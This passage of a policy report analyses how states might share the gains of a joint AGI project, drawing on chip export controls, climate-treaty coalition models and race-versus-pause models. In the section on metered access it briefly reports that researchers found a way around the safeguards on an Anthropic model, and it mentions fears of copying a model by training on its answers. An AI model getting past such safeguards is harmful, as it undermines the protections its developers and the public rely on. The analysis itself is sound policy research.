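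Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 to align with American policy. Its five largest toolmakers' combined sales to China later fell for the first time, by about a tenth, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in calling the controls a failure, but it takes the sales figures from Nikkei Asia. In June 2026 China put 40 Japanese organisations on export-control and watch lists, according to Hsiao's (2026) *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*. In September China imposed deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* links this apparent campaign to the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, so chip controls were not its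 only cause.

Taiwan has the strongest position in chip fabrication, but in its 2026 agreements with the United States, most of the promised money goes from Taiwan to the United States. Taiwanese companies are to invest \$250 billion there, and Taiwan will guarantee another \$250 billion of credit, according to Boursorama's *Taïwan se dit confiant quant au maintien des droits de douane*. In return, Taiwan got a 15 percent tariff and preferential treatment for its chips. Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* reports that Taiwan expects to keep these terms under the new American tariff plans of November.

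TSMC raised its planned American investment to \$265 billion in July, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional \$100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC will own the factories and sell what they make, so the investment is not a gift. But it may weaken Taiwan's future claim by giving the United States a substitute on its own soil. Taiwan's cabinet says the company's most advanced technology will stay at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US\$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). Keeping that technology in Taiwan protects the most valuable part of the chokepoint.

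The United States has also organised a supply-chain group, Pax Silica, whose members include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). 何 reported that Taiwan attended the group's June summit without being a signatory. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and security, but none on dividing revenue from AI.

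### Control of a company without control of its factory

The Nexperia dispute shows how little a legal claim can be worth when production is elsewhere. In 2018 the Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products. In September 2025 the Dutch government took effective control of Nexperia on national security grounds. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and Honda had to halt production of some cars.

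China lifted the ban after the American and Chinese presidents met, and the Dutch government gave up control of Nexperia in November. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that a Dutch court kept the company's Chinese chief executive suspended and ordered an investigation. A year later, Nexperia was seeking about \$2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for \$2 billion in damages* (2026). Court-appointed officials were looking for investors, and Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the officials had proposed separating the Chinese operations.

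Wingtech says the latest Dutch ruling in the Nexperia dispute has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). China's leverage in the dispute came from chips that are much easier to make than AI processors, but that carmakers could not replace within weeks. A joint AGI project could be just as vulnerable to a member that supplies an ordinary part nobody has stockpiled.

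### Why these shares fall short of the theoretical ones

In the three-state example, a state loses its share only if it fails to agree on one. A real Supplier may also depend on the Leader for its defence. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, Japan and South Korea have American defence treaties, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Protection may therefore be part of what these states receive for cooperating, though it does not appear in any trade agreement. Their dependence also makes a threat to withhold machines from the United States hard to believe.

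The American parts in ASML's machines weaken the Supplier's other threat, to work with the Challenger. If Washington can veto ASML's sales to China, the Netherlands is closer to the variant in which the Supplier's guaranteed share is zero. But the veto works only if foreign companies obey it, and this year China adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

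Companies also bargain for themselves. In another paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that a dominant state can benefit from pressing a foreign firm when the firm loses less from the concession than the state gains. TSMC, for example, can compare the cost of an American factory with the tariffs it would avoid. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, offered chipmakers this choice in September, saying that companies manufacturing in America would get tariff relief and others would pay (聯合新聞網, *美商務部長：台灣將投資美國300億美元 評估開徵新半導體關稅*). TSMC's shareholders do not bear the full loss if Taiwan's bargaining power falls.

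Even without these handicaps, the Supplier might get only its minimum. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's point that a dominant state can arrange a deal that benefits everyone and still choose the version closest to its own preferences. In the example, that version would be 60–20–20, the stable division that is best for the Leader and worst for the Supplier.

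But the shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because suppliers already collect part of their share through prices. ASML had revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025, though much of this covered its costs and the profit belongs to its shareholders. To get a public share of AGI's gains, the Dutch government would have to tax that profit or negotiate for more, such as the founding membership that the research organisation Forethought proposes for supply-chain states. The other members could reasonably ask the Dutch government to count ASML's profits on the project's chips towards the Dutch share.

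## How far have transfers enlarged coalitions in climate simulations?

Economists have modelled climate treaties for about three decades. These treaties face the same difficulty as the free-safety case, because a country that stays out still benefits when the members cut their emissions. Many of the models use estimated costs and damages for real regions, so they show what side payments might achieve among states as unequal as the United States, China and India.

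### Why treaties without payments stay small

Most of the models borrow a definition of stability that Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised in 1983 for price-fixing cartels. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving on its own (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). The modellers assume that when one member leaves, the others stay together and adjust their plans.

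A simple case shows why such treaties tend to be small. It uses the type of payoffs in Colmer (2011), *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*. Suppose every country gains 1 from each unit of emissions that anyone cuts, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If n identical countries sign a treaty, each counts the benefit to the other members and cuts n units. Each member then gains n² and pays n²/2, netting n²/2. If one leaves, the remaining members cut only n − 1 units each and the leaver cuts 1, so the leaver nets (n − 1)² + ½. Countries already outside the treaty cut 1 unit either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

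| Members | Each gets by staying | Each would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews early work by Scott Barrett and by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, which typically found that only treaties with two or three signatories would hold, however many countries there were. Later models with unequal countries produced some larger treaties, but mainly among countries that suffered little from pollution, and these treaties achieved little.

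### Paying members what they could get by leaving

In the mid-2000s several economists, including Hans-Peter Weikard, proposed a transfer scheme designed to prevent single departures. It first gives each member its exit payoff and then divides whatever remains. If eᵢ is member i's exit payoff and V is the treaty's total worth to its members, member i receives:

xᵢ = eᵢ + λᵢ × (V − the sum of all members' exit payoffs)

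The weights λᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1. The scheme prevents single departures from every treaty that passes the lone-exit test.

Eyckmans and Finus (2009) prove in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* that at least one stable coalition always exists under this scheme, although it may be a single country on its own. The proof relies on the fact that a new member's exit payoff is what it was getting as an outsider, so it gains by joining only if the enlarged treaty has something left over after covering every member's exit payoff. If an outsider wants to join, the larger treaty therefore also passes the lone-exit test. The treaty can keep growing until no other country wants to join.

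They also prove that when outsiders benefit from a treaty, the scheme stabilises the treaty that produces the most for the world among those that pass the test. They call the scheme only "almost" ideal because that treaty may still leave many countries out. When outsiders lose from a treaty, and a new member always adds at least what it could make outside, the only stable outcome is that every country joins.

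The weights don't affect which treaties survive single departures, but they can affect whether a group would leave. In the race-like version of the three-state example, 54 is left over after each state receives its exit payoff (42, 4 and 0). If the states divide the 54 equally, they get 60, 22 and 18. No state would leave on its own, but the Leader and the Supplier get 78 between them and could get 80 by leaving as a pair.

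The project can avoid this by giving the Supplier half of the remaining 54 and the other two a quarter each. The shares become 55.5, 17.5 and 27, and no state or pair would leave. A division is in the core only if the Supplier gets at least 37 percent of the surplus. Equal weights don't account for how much the Supplier could add to a smaller project.

### Four countries, one of them unharmed by pollution

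In a small example from Grabisch and colleagues, countries 1, 2 and 3 suffer from pollution and country 4 does not. The four countries' payoffs total 23.707 if they act separately and 27.813 if all cooperate. Without transfers, the only stable treaties are between two countries that suffer from pollution.

The next table applies the lone-exit test to their published payoffs. The sums are calculated from their table and are not results they report. The last column gives the share of the possible gain of 4.106 that all four countries, including those outside the coalition, would obtain together.

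| Members | Worth to members | Sum of exit payoffs | Can transfers prevent single exits? | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 18.058 | 17.638 | Yes | 34% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 21.741 | 22.171 | No | 62% |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 23.444 | 23.188 | Yes | 75% |
| All four | 27.813 | 28.999 | No | 100% |

Transfers can therefore enlarge the treaty from two countries to three and more than double what it achieves. The extra member is country 4, which gains nothing from cleaner air but can cut emissions. A small payment is enough to keep it in the treaty, because it would gain nothing by free riding. If the members split the surplus equally, countries 1 and 2 each pay it about 0.49. Country 3 prefers to stay outside, where it gets 3.333 without paying anyone.

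The same three countries show why other rules for sharing gains can fail even when a stable division exists. In the next table, Nash's rule uses no cooperation as its threat point, and the Chander–Tulkens rule shares the gain in proportion to pollution damage.

| Rule | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 4 | Would anyone leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit payoffs | 12.094 | 6.594 | 4.500 | |
| Nash, equal weights | 12.004 | 6.504 | 4.935 | Countries 1 and 2 |
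| Shapley | 12.034 | 6.534 | 4.877 | Countries 1 and 2 |
| Chander–Tulkens | 12.222 | 6.722 | 4.500 | No |
| Optimal scheme, equal weights | 12.179 | 6.679 | 4.585 | No |

Nash's and Shapley's rules pay country 4 too much and leave the other two with less than they could get outside the treaty. They also make the original pairs without country 4 unstable, because country 4 would now want to join them. The only stable treaties under either rule are between country 4 and one other country, and these achieve 32 percent of the possible gain, slightly less than the world would achieve without transfers.

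The Chander–Tulkens rule succeeds here because the two members that could profit from free riding are also the two that pollution harms, which won't always be the case. Colmer compares the three conventional rules in another numerical example and finds that none reliably produces a stable treaty or the best one available. In Eyckmans and Finus's four-player example, Shapley's rule and the equal-weight Nash rule produce no stable coalition. The optimal scheme holds three players together, and total payoffs reach 75.5 percent of their maximum, compared with 45.3 percent under the best of the conventional rules they tried.

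Grabisch and colleagues also consider a penalty for leaving, such as a fine or a loss of reputation. Without optimal transfers, a penalty of 1.424 is enough to keep every member in the four-country treaty. But the treaty may still not form, because countries in their model join one at a time, and a treaty that starts with one of the countries that suffer damage still stops at two members. All four join only if country 4 moves first, which happens with a probability of 19 percent.

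Optimal transfers would greatly reduce the exit cost needed to keep all four countries in the treaty. Their exit payoffs add up to 1.186 more than the treaty is worth, so a cost of about 0.30 for any country that left would be enough. A joint project that used deposits to discourage departures could therefore require much smaller deposits if it also set the side payments well.

### Six regions

*An Empirical Assessment of Measures to Enhance the Success of Global Climate Treaties* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2004) uses the CLIMNEG World Simulation (CWS) model, which links economic growth, emissions, temperature and damage from 1990 to 2330. The model has six regions: the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. Eyckmans and Finus test every single treaty that could form among these regions, from two members to all six.

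Full cooperation raises the average cut in emissions from about 4 percent to 37 percent. China would have to cut its emissions by 68 percent because it can do so cheaply. China and the countries grouped as "rest of the world" would lose by cooperating, while the other four regions would gain. Without transfers, China would want to leave every treaty it could belong to, while the EU would never want to leave one.

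No treaty of any size is stable without transfers. Eight are internally stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving, but in each case some outsider would gain by joining, and a member would then leave the enlarged treaty.

Eyckmans and Finus then try several rules that give each member what it would have without any treaty and divide the gains by fixed weights, based on measures such as population, wealth and emissions. Each rule allows at least one stable treaty, but no stable treaty has more than three members. Under most of the rules, these small treaties can still achieve half or more of the possible gain.

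With equal weights, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world form a stable treaty without any of the rich regions. Equal sharing gives the poorer regions so much that the United States, Japan and the EU do better outside. Many of the rules that Eyckmans and Finus test for their moral appeal correct a division that favours rich regions, but produce one that those regions would refuse.

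A larger treaty can do less good than a smaller one. One treaty with five of the six regions produces less for the world than a treaty with only two, Japan and the region grouped as "rest of the world". A treaty's benefit depends mainly on whether its members include both regions that can cut emissions cheaply and regions that value the cuts enough to pay for them.

### Twelve regions

*Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* (Weikard and Dellink, 2008) tests the optimal scheme in the Stability of Coalitions (STACO) model, which covers a century and divides the world into twelve regions. The paper finds stable treaties with up to six members. The best treaty has five: the United States, China, India, the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe, and a group of fast-growing Asian economies. It achieves 46 percent of the gain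 from full cooperation.

The next table gives discounted payoffs over the century in billions of US dollars. For the members, they include the transfers.

| Region | No treaty | Best stable treaty | Transfer received |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,117 | 1,603 | −663 |
| China | 298 | 415 | 452 |
| India | 268 | 485 | 83 |
| Central and eastern Europe | 71 | 138 | 64 |
| Fast-growing Asian economies | 136 | 261 | 64 |
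| European Union (outside) | 1,240 | 2,595 | 0 |
| Japan (outside) | 943 | 1,933 | 0 |

The United States makes all the payments and still gains \$486 billion. China makes the largest cuts, about half of its emissions in the first year, and without payments it would be worse off than with no treaty. The EU gains the most, \$1,355 billion, without joining. A treaty can therefore benefit every member and still look very unfair to the one that pays.

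The treaty also holds by a very small margin. By leaving, the United States would lose \$9 billion and the other four members between \$1 billion and \$3 billion each. These losses total \$16 billion, about half a percent of what the treaty is worth to its members. If the modellers had underestimated the exit payoffs by one percent, no transfers could hold the treaty together. A joint AGI project with a similarly narrow margin would depend on estimates accurate to within one percent, which nobody could make.

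### Why differences between countries can help

Transfers change how inequality between countries affects coalitions. Colmer varies how much countries differ in their costs and benefits while keeping the averages the same. Under the optimal transfer scheme, stable treaties have more members and achieve a larger share of the possible gain as these differences grow.

The rows below illustrate this with the simple payoffs from the start of the section. In each row, four countries would together cut 16 units and gain 32 if they all cooperated. The rows differ only in which countries benefit from the cuts and which can make them.

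| The four countries | Worth of full cooperation | Sum of exit payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All four benefit and can cut emissions equally | 32 | 38 |
| Two get all the benefit, and the other two make all the cuts | 32 | 32 |
| One gets all the benefit, and the other three make all the cuts | 32 | 0 |

Identical countries are the hardest to keep in a coalition because each can leave and still benefit from the others' emissions cuts. When only one country benefits, it cannot free-ride, because the others would stop cutting emissions if it left. In the two lower rows, the countries that make the cuts would refuse to take part without payment, so these differences help only if countries can pay one another.

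In the three-state example, the Supplier is partly like a country that cuts emissions for others. If it cared only about payment, it would be as easy to keep as country 4. But in the free-safety case it also values safety, and it gets 28 by staying outside. A coalition is helped when the states that contribute most are not the ones that get the most benefit for free. Differences in size or wealth don't guarantee this.

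Countries may also object to inequality itself. Rogna and Vogt's *Coalition Formation with Optimal Transfers when Players are Heterogeneous and Inequality Averse* applies the optimal scheme to players who have this preference. In principle, a country that disliked being ahead of others would get less satisfaction from free riding, so the members could pay it less to stay. But one that disliked being behind might demand more than its exit payoff, particularly if a richer member received a larger share for having a better alternative.

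### Letting members renegotiate

Weikard and Dellink get larger treaties by dividing the century into two periods, with a new treaty in each. The second treaty gives countries two reasons to stay in the first. Its surplus goes only to countries that belong to both treaties, and if a country leaves the first, the others can later choose whichever stable treaty is worst for it. This threat is believable because the treaty they choose would be stable.

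The best second treaty is always the same five-member one. The first treaty depends on when the renegotiation takes place.

| Renegotiation after | Regions in the first treaty | Share of possible gain over the century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12 | 52% |
| 20 years | 12 | 59% |
| 30 years | 11 | 62% |
| 50 years | 8 | 57% |
| 90 years | 5 | 47% |

When renegotiation comes early, many years remain to reward or punish countries. All twelve regions therefore join at first, but that full treaty doesn't last long. Renegotiating after thirty years is the best compromise, with only the EU outside during the first period. Japan pays \$779 billion during those years and would gain \$650 billion by leaving if there were no second period.

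A joint AGI project could copy this by reserving some equity or later revenue for states that had belonged from the start. But the threat of exclusion from the next agreement works only if states that leave still need the other members. A state that could build a lasting lead in the first few years would have little reason to fear exclusion. Renegotiation would then do more to keep the weaker states in the project than to keep the strongest one.

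### How far the results apply to AGI

The biggest difference between climate and AGI is how much outsiders can gain without joining. Nobody can exclude a country from a more stable climate, but a joint AGI project could refuse to let a state that left use its models or share its profits, which would lower that state's exit payoff. In the four-country example, outsiders would have to lose about 22 percent of what they gain from the others' cooperation before transfers could keep all four in the coalition. A project could probably withhold that much if its main product were a commercial service, but it could not if its main benefit were a lower risk of disaster, which outsiders would share.

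Members of an AGI project could also refuse applicants. The standard climate models let any country join. *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory* (Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix, 2008) compares this rule with treaties whose members vote on applicants. A treaty that is stable when anyone can join remains stable when members can refuse, and some others become stable too. Eyckmans and Finus concluded from their six-region study that such changes to membership rules may be as important as transfers. The power to refuse applicants matters most when a newcomer would destabilize an otherwise stable treaty, as in the eight treaties that failed only because another region wanted to join. It doesn't help to keep an existing member that wants to leave.

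Economists have much better data on climate change than anyone has on AGI, and can estimate each region's cost of cutting emissions and the damage warming will do. Even so, Finus and colleagues put the worldwide benefit of cutting a ton of carbon at \$77, about twice the \$37.40 in the original STACO model. For AGI, states would have to estimate the exit payoffs before anyone had built the system. With equal weights, a state would gain as much by exaggerating its exit payoff as by exaggerating its solo value under Nash's rule.

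The climate simulations also provide little evidence about groups that leave together, since they test only single departures. Testing only single departures may be reasonable for a treaty in which leavers mostly save the cost of cutting emissions. It is less safe for an AGI project, because a Leader and a Supplier that left together could build a rival project.

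## What changes when the payment is AI capability instead of money?

In the climate simulations, the United States can pay China hundreds of billions of dollars without caring how China spends the money. If a state transfers chips, models or training methods instead, the recipient could use them to compete with it or even attack it.

### Does a state mind if its partner gains more?

Political scientists argued over this question in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A state's relative gains are its gains measured against those of its rivals. Joseph Grieco, whom CORDIS, the European Union's research database, credits with bringing the idea into game theory in 1988, wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as:

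U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state dislikes falling behind. The state refuses the deal if U is negative, which happens when it gains less than k/(1 + k) of what its partner gains. With k = 1, a state that would gain 10 refuses if its partner would gain more than 20.

When two states are dividing money, side payments can keep concern about relative gains from blocking a deal. An equal split leaves neither state behind, so both accept it however much weight, k, they put on relative gains. With k = 1, each state needs at least a third of the total gain. Relative gains are a bigger obstacle when the benefit can't be divided and money can't offset it, as with a military advantage.

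Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose a state compares itself with the average of all the others, and k is again 1. It needs to gain half as much as its partner in a world of two states, but only an eighth as much in a world of five, because the deal also moves it ahead of the three states outside.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the argument instead of answering it. *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) also traces the result to two inaccurate assumptions. The researcher behind a project described on CORDIS disputes the result for public goods. The formula supports this objection, because if some states pay for safety that protects everyone, each payer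 falls behind every state that did not.

Averaging relative gains over many states also makes little sense if the United States compares itself mainly with China. Snidal accepted that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states matter most, as they do in AI.

Robert Powell's 1991 article, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, links concern about relative gains to the constraints states face. In its model, a partner's lead is dangerous if the partner could gain more than it lost by using force to exploit that lead. Otherwise, a state can safely accept the smaller gain. Grieco called the model constructive but thought it left out other reasons to care about relative gains.

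Powell's argument implies that k depends on what the payment is. A government might not mind a rival gaining more from AI-designed medicines, but it would mind a great deal if the rival gained more from AI that finds weaknesses in military networks.

### Why capability looks cheap

If a state pays its partner one unit of money, its own gain falls by 1 and its partner's rises by 1. The payer's satisfaction falls by 1 + 2k and the recipient's rises by the same amount, so the payer loses one unit of satisfaction for each unit the recipient gains.

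A state that gives away a copy of a model still has the model. If the copy is worth one unit to the recipient, the recipient's satisfaction rises by 1 + k, while the payer's falls by only k, because its partner has gained relative to it. The payer now loses k/(1 + k) for each unit of satisfaction the recipient gains.

| k | Cost of one unit of satisfaction, paid in money | Paid in copied capability |
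|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Copying is always cheaper, even between hostile states. The recipient could also pay for the copy. If k = 1 and the copy is worth 9, any price between 3 and 6 leaves both states better off. By this logic, the Leader should be willing to sell its best model even to its most hostile rival.

The United States has mostly withheld AI capability instead of sharing it. An essay in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes the chip controls that began in October 2022 as an attempt to slow China's progress. The simple model understates what a state gives up by sharing capability because it leaves out what the recipient can do with it afterwards.

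### A gift that strengthens the case for leaving

Suppose the Leader in the three-state example gives the Challenger a model that raises the Challenger's solo value from 10 to 16, and nothing else changes. The Shapley division moves from 60–20–20 to 59–22–19. The Leader and the Supplier each lose 1, although the Supplier had no say in the transfer. Under Nash's rule, the division would move from 63⅓–23⅓–13⅓ to 61⅓–27⅓–11⅓, and the Leader and the Supplier would each lose 2.

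The Challenger's minimum in the core also rises from 10 to 16. Its maximum stays at 20, so the Shapley division is no longer stable. Under the new Shapley division, the Leader and the Supplier would get 78 between them, but they could make 80 by leaving the Challenger out. If the gift raised the Challenger's solo value above 20, no division would be stable, because the Challenger would insist on more than it adds by joining the other two.

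The Leader loses more if the gift also helps the Challenger work with the Supplier. If that pair could make 46 instead of 40, the most the Leader could get in the core would fall from 60 to 54.

If the figures are annual, the Challenger can claim the higher minimum every year until the capability becomes obsolete. The Leader could therefore give up more through a single gift than it appeared to at the time. Money can have the same effect if the Challenger spends it on chips, so the two kinds of payment differ most when export controls stop the Challenger from buying them.

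The Leader can avoid this problem by offering capability that the Challenger would lose if it left. The Challenger would still benefit while it stayed in the project, but its solo value would stay at 10.

### What the recipient would keep

Metered access to a model comes closest to this, since the provider supplies each use and can limit it. The US order that interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows both the advantage of metered access for the giver and its danger for the recipient.

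According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on the evening of 12 June, applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it.

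The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing and earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

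The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned against building on models that somebody could switch off overnight.

A state that expected to lose access to the AI one year in four would value that access at no more than three quarters of its full worth, and even less if the interruption was likely to come during a crisis. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that other countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. CEPA, another think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. Neither gives figures for how many have switched.

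Satellite navigation offers stronger evidence, because states have had decades to respond. The United States deliberately weakened the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The power to withdraw a payment may therefore keep the recipient's solo value low at first, but later give the recipient a reason to raise it.

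Access to a model can also let others copy its capabilities. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that US officials feared a group linked to China could reproduce Mythos's abilities by training another model on its answers.

The payer can also easily cut off computing power in its own territory, but it may be unable to take back what the recipient has already made with that power. If the Leader lets the Challenger train a model on the Leader's machines and take the trained model home, the Leader has given away much more than computer time. It could avoid this by requiring the model to stay on its machines.

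After a state sends chips abroad, it mainly controls how many more it sends. But the world's computing capacity is growing so fast that any one delivery soon matters less.

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have permanently limited such deliveries. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that it gave preferential access to 18 close allies, nearly shut out countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. Allies in the capped group objected, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

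Washington then moved towards separate deals. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip with reduced performance, in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in exchange for 25 percent. In November the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. An executive order in July had created an American AI export programme to support packages of chips, models and applications for foreign buyers.

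These were commercial sales that did not require the buyers to join a common project, but they show that the United States will trade computing power for money and security commitments, even with its main rival. According to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, chip controls were still the real focus of US–China AI negotiations in May 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that smuggling and more efficient methods weaken control over chips, and recommends controlling access to running models as well.

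A copy of a model's weights raises a state's solo value less if the state can already download a model that is nearly as capable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly released weights, on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The test covered only cyberattacks, but it suggests that a copy of the best closed model would still be valuable, while a copy of an old one might add little.

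Know-how is probably the hardest payment to limit, because it can improve every later model the recipient builds. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had lifted most of its controls by 2000.

### Would a smaller gap prevent a race?

Capability payments narrow the gap between the leading state and the others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) suggests, based on a model, that a narrower gap can either help or harm a pause.

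In the model, a Frontrunner and a Laggard each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or pause its development. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states suffer damage of C. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage.

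The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the Laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
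| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the bottom row, a Frontrunner far ahead can be willing to pause even if the Laggard races. The Laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent, which may persuade it to accept the danger.

Suppose a capability payment reduced the Frontrunner's chance from 88 to 73 percent. If C were 3, the Laggard would no longer insist on racing, and both states could pause if they trusted each other. But if C were 4, both would have paused without the payment. With it, a mutual race would also be stable, so the pause would be less secure.

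A promise to share the results works better in this model. If the losing state still receives 30 percent of the value of a safe win, W falls to 0.7. Both states then pause when C is 3 and the Frontrunner's chance of winning is 88 percent. The Frontrunner can keep its lead, but the Laggard must believe that the Frontrunner will honour the promise after winning.

The numbers are only illustrative. The two states choose once, and Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent risk from surveys of expert opinion. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

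### How long the Leader would have to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures the same danger in months. A follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has discovered. If its own research advances at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month, the follower catches a leader that has stopped after:

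T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

In Gan's full model, research can also speed up over time. In the main example, the follower is 6 months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. Diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, then fades as the follower runs out of things to copy.

During a pause, the leader must have time to discover a secret programme and restart its own before the other state catches up. The less time catching up would take, the more intensive monitoring must be, and neither state will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. With the costs and benefits Gan chose, the agreement can hold only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years, even though neither state's AI has improved.

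The next table keeps the follower six months behind but makes its own research faster, as a transfer of computing power might.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Months to catch up at the start | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 (equal computing power) | 4.4 | It cannot begin |

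With equal computing power, deterring a secret programme would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The pause could still begin if monitoring cost half as much. A Leader that wanted to pay in computing power might therefore have to arrange cheap inspections first, or keep the machines on its own territory.

Halving the rate at which know-how spreads adds 2.9 months to the leader's lead, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. A project that shared its research openly, as the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China pause would, could lose some of the protection that slow diffusion provides.

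Gan presents the figures as illustrations, and they depend heavily on the assumed risks. If the risks are as high as in the scenario behind the model, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The main example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable. A follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after restarting. The follower's lead would matter mainly if the follower could use the advantage before then, perhaps by force, which is the condition Powell emphasised.

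Safety research is safer to share than capability because, in Gan's model, it has no effect on capability and so doesn't help the follower catch up faster. When Gan requires the follower to match the leader's safety research during the pause, the agreement can last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because a safer pause is worth more to both states. In practice, some safety methods may also make AI systems more useful, so the leader would have to choose which ones to share.

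## Can states agree on shares if they disagree about how large the gains are and when they will come?

In the examples so far, every state has known what each coalition is worth. Real governments would have to guess, and their guesses would often differ. One might feel almost certain of building AGI first while its partner thought the race was even, and they might expect AGI in different decades. Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal that would benefit both, but disagreement about dates gives states something to trade.

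### Why states miss deals that would benefit them

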